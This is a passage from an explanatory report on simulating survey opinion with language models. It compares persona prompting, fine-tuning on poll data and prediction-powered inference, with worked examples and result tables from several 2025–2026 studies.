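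The team instead gave each persona lasting differences from others in its party. It randomly drew each persona's interest in politics, the importance the persona attaches to six values such as tradition and security, and its departures from the party's usual view on particular issues. One persona's prompt describes its views on climate policy as "somewhat more conservative than most people who share your general politics". Personas with little interest in politics depart from the party line more often, in keeping with Converse's account of the public. The team then adjusted the answers so that the percentages for the whole public and for each party matched a survey.

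To compare this method fairly with others, they set each one, where possible, to the point at which personas were 90% as consistent as people. The error below is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the simulated and human correlations:

| Survey and model | Second sample of people | New personas | Best other personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy survey, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
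| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| Federal spending survey, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Policy survey, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending survey, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new personas had the lowest error in all six tests. They closed between 18% and 66% of the gap in error between the best alternative and a second sample of people. The team tuned the method only on the policy survey with Qwen, and changed only the names of the issues for the other five tests. Adding irrelevant details such as hobbies didn't produce the same gain, so prompt length doesn't explain it. The method did less well with GPT-6.1-Sol, a frontier model. After the adjustment to each party's percentages, a plain instruction to hold mixed views gave a smaller error (1.91) than the new personas did (2.22).

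That adjustment requires the survey's results for the public and for each party, so the method can't be used to find out what share of people support a policy. It could help a campaign that already has those percentages and wants to know which opinions go together.

### Fine-tuning on survey results

Developers can also train a model further on polls, much as Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on choices in experiments. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with separate results for 22 groups. The team gave base models a question and a group, such as people in the South, and adjusted the parameters to bring the probabilities of the answer letters closer to the percentages of that group who chose each answer. Like pre-training, this method penalizes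 a model for exaggerating the majority.

They then tested the models on about 500 questions from other Pew surveys, and on 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The distances below count near misses on the answer scale as smaller errors:

| | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3 70B, best simple prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
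| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Second sample of people | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning cut the distance by about a third on the Pew questions and by 40% on the others, but the model was still about three times as far from the public as a second sample of people was. The distance fell about as much for groups missing from the training data as for groups in it. For adults under 30, for example, the distance for Llama 2 7B fell from 0.185 to 0.096. More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training questions gave roughly three-quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that one of their models would need 25 times the full dataset to reach a distance of 0.07.

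An independent trial was less encouraging. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested small models on two Pew questions from after the period that SubPOP covers. Compared with demographic prompts alone, SubPOP training changed the error in the average answer from 48% to 45% of the true value on one question and from 31% to 33% on the other. On a third question, about how much people had eaten the day before, it raised the error from 88% to 181%. Three questions are too few to overturn a result based on hundreds, and this trial compared averages instead of whole distributions. Its results still matter because a pollster usually cares about one particular question.

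Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a very small Llama model on Pew questions and cut the distance between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. Choosing one better temperature for all questions, without fine-tuning, cut the distance to 0.17, which is over half of that gain. How well the training carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. As a side effect, a version that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively.

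### When fine-tuning makes people more alike

Fine-tuning can also make a model more accurate about individuals while further reducing the variety of its answers. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned Tulu 3, a post-trained 70-billion-parameter model, on the World Values Survey answers of people in twelve countries, then tested it on six new questions. It predicted 57.9% of answers correctly, up from 49.7% before fine-tuning, but giving everyone the most common answer in their country would have been right 63.2% of the time. The overall distribution of its answers moved closer to people's, but the standard deviation fell from 64% of the human figure to 50%. For Nigeria it was 11%, compared with 70–87% for the Western countries, although Nigerians were in the training data.

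*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that with more than about 3,000 training examples, the typical diversity of fine-tuned models' answers stayed within 10% of its target in all twelve combinations of four models and three surveys. Smaller training sets sometimes made diversity worse.

The type of training may explain part of the disagreement. Ziaei trained Tulu to prefer a person's real answer to an alternative, and this objective, unlike cross-entropy, doesn't reward matching the share of people who gave each answer. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because ordinary fine-tuning on example answers also slightly reduced the spread in one of Ziaei's smaller models, from 73% to 68% of the human figure. Anyone who fine-tunes a model on survey data should therefore check the spread of answers within each group as well as accuracy.

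### Combining predictions with a small survey

A researcher who can afford a small survey doesn't have to rely on any of these corrections. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the survey to measure and remove the average error in a model's predictions for a large population.

Suppose a city knows the age, sex, education and district of 10,000 residents. From these profiles, a model predicts that 72% of them support a new tram line. The city also asks 400 residents, chosen at random. Of these, 58% say yes, but the model had predicted 70% for the same people. The estimate is

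average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) in the survey

= 72% + (58% − 70%) = 60%

The model's prediction was 12 points too high for the people who answered, so the method subtracts 12 points from its prediction for everyone, which gives 60%. A constant overstatement of support doesn't affect this estimate. If the model overstated support by another ten points throughout, its predictions would be 82% for everyone and 80% for the people who answered, and the estimate would still be 60%. The estimate is two points above the survey's own 58% because the model's predictions suggest that the 400 people happen to include slightly too few likely supporters.

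The predictions can also make the estimate more precise. With n people in the survey and N profiles, the standard error is approximately

√( variance of (answer − prediction) / n + variance of predictions / N )

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the model predicts one or the other for each person, the difference between answer and prediction is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. If the model is right about 75% of individuals, the variance of the differences is 0.25 − 0.12² = 0.236, where 0.12 is the size of the average difference. The variance of the answers is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, so the model has removed almost none of the uncertainty. At 85% accuracy, the variance of the differences falls to 0.136.

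| Individuals predicted correctly | Standard error | Survey of equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| No model, survey only | 2.5 points | 400 people |
| 65% | 2.9 points | 280 people |
| 75% | 2.5 points | 400 people |
| 85% | 1.9 points | 680 people |

A model that is right about 75% of individuals therefore adds nothing to the survey in this example, and a worse one makes the estimate less precise. A refinement avoids this loss by multiplying every prediction by a number λ between 0 and 1. When λ is 0 the method ignores the model, and when λ is 1 it is the same as the version above. Researchers choose the λ that gives the smallest estimated error. For the 75% model, λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 59% with a standard error of 2.2 points.

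### How much the predictions add in practice

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. Files from the US Census Bureau supplied over three million profiles for each. The table gives the average gain in precision as the percentage of extra respondents that would have had the same effect:

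| Source of the predictions | Opinion questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Conventional program trained on earlier surveys | 7.5% | 12.2% |

For a survey of 1,000 people, the best language model therefore helps less than 30 extra interviews would. The gains differed widely between questions, and for a few health questions the conventional program helped as much as adding about a third more respondents. If predictions are well scaled and the profile file is very large, the equivalent number of respondents is n / (1 − R²), where n is the number of people surveyed and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the predictions explain. Demographic facts explain little of the variation in most opinions, so no program that relies on them can add much.

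Krsteski and colleagues tested the method with only 100 human answers per question. Without correction, the four kinds of simulation had average errors of 35–86%, all worse than the 24% error of a crude baseline that used random answers or, for the food question, the previous day's answers. With the best λ, the errors fell to 3–5%, but most of this improvement came from the 100 human answers. The average λ was 0.15 for the food question and 0.3 and 0.05 for the Pew questions, so the corrected estimates made little use of the simulations. The simulations improved precision by 1–7% on average. With λ fixed at 1, they made the estimates less precise than the 100 answers alone.

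The same study tested ways to divide 1,000 human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its predictions. The error was smallest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for correction. The same answer can't be used for both, because a model predicts the people it was trained on more accurately than it predicts everyone else.

Wei and Zhu stress that the method corrects the model's errors but not the survey's. If opponents of the tram line are less likely to answer the survey, both the 58% and the 60% are too high. The profiles and the survey also have to represent the same population.

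### Checks before paying for a survey

*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two checks that can help people decide whether a simulation is worth pursuing before they have a survey. The checks need few or no human answers. The paper tests them on nine models, which rated from 1 to 6 how harmful various claims could be to particular groups.

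The first check is whether the simulated answers are arithmetically possible. If simulated men rate a claim at 2 on average and simulated women at 4, the average for a population of men and women can't be 5. A stricter version requires a single mix of men and women, such as half and half, to explain the averages for every claim on a topic. The team tested 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt on divisive subjects such as abortion. Only 12 produced averages that could plausibly fall between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80% of the claims. Models that give men and women nearly the same rating fail this test easily, because a tiny deviation puts the average outside the range.

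The second check compares the simulation with what any informed person would expect. Men and women should not differ about whether the claim "A circle is round" is harmful, but when three versions of GPT-3.5 simulated ratings of a set of such obvious claims, the averages were 0.4 to 0.7 points higher for women than for men. GPT-4 passed that test but showed almost no difference between men and women on abortion, where public opinion research finds one. None of the nine models passed the full set of checks.

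Fixing one fault could worsen another. After Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, the model met every expectation about differences between men and women, but its pass rate on the basic arithmetic check fell from 44% to 19%.

These checks can show that a simulation is wrong but not that it is right. A model that estimates 30% for men, 50% for women and 40% for the public passes the arithmetic check even if the true figures are 60%, 80% and 70%.

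### Comparison with a table of past answers

Where survey data exist, a simulation should beat the simplest use of them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with the same demographic traits. They built the table from half the respondents to each of two surveys and tested it on people from the other half.

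| | American attitudes, 10 questions | Values in 63 countries, 16 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% correct | 38.8% correct |
| Best language model | 58.9% correct | 27.7% correct |

On the American questions, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did better than either, at 62.2%. Giving partial credit for near misses didn't put the language models ahead. The models were much better at totals, especially when asked for percentages, which agrees with earlier comparisons of described and enacted distributions.

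The models also made people's identities matter too much. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulations. Chen and colleagues found that, for a company looking for the group most favourable to an idea, the simulations would exaggerate the differences between groups two- to fourfold and pick the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. The larger models were no better in this respect than the smallest.

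The lookup table has an advantage in this comparison because it is built from thousands of people's answers to the test questions, while the language models received none. No such table exists for a question that nobody has asked before. Wei and Zhu estimated the size of that advantage for one question, which asked people to rate their own health. GPT-5-mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's answers, nearly as high as those of a conventional program trained on 1,000 respondents (0.46). But surveys have asked about health for decades, and the model could have learned the pattern from published results, so it might do worse on a new subject.

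### New issues and rarely surveyed groups

The corrections are weakest on new subjects because each depends on human answers to the same question or a similar one. Prediction-powered inference requires answers to the question itself, and the attitude-based personas require the question's published totals. Fine-tuning requires neither, but it works best when the new topic resembles the topics in its training data. Uncorrected simulations are also weakest on new subjects, as Verasight's June 2026 test showed.

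Better methods can work with less human data. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a method by Huang and colleagues that learns how each group's answers differ from others' and needs 53–69% fewer real responses. But a researcher asking the first question of its kind still has no data to train on.

A correction for the whole public can also be wrong for each group within it. Suppose a model overstates support by 20 points among men and 4 points among women. With equal numbers of each, the average error is 12 points. Subtracting 12 from everyone gives the right total but leaves men 8 points too high and women 8 points too low, which doubles the error for women. In the food survey, Krsteski and colleagues found that correcting the overall average cut the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%, although the error fell for all five other groups they checked.

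The remedy is to correct each group separately, but this requires a survey with enough members of each group. If a religious minority makes up 3% of a city's residents, a survey of 400 will include about 12 of its members. An estimate based on their answers alone would have a standard error of about 14 points. Adding a model that predicted 85% of their answers correctly would reduce this only to about 11 points, and 12 answers are too few to establish whether the model is that accurate.
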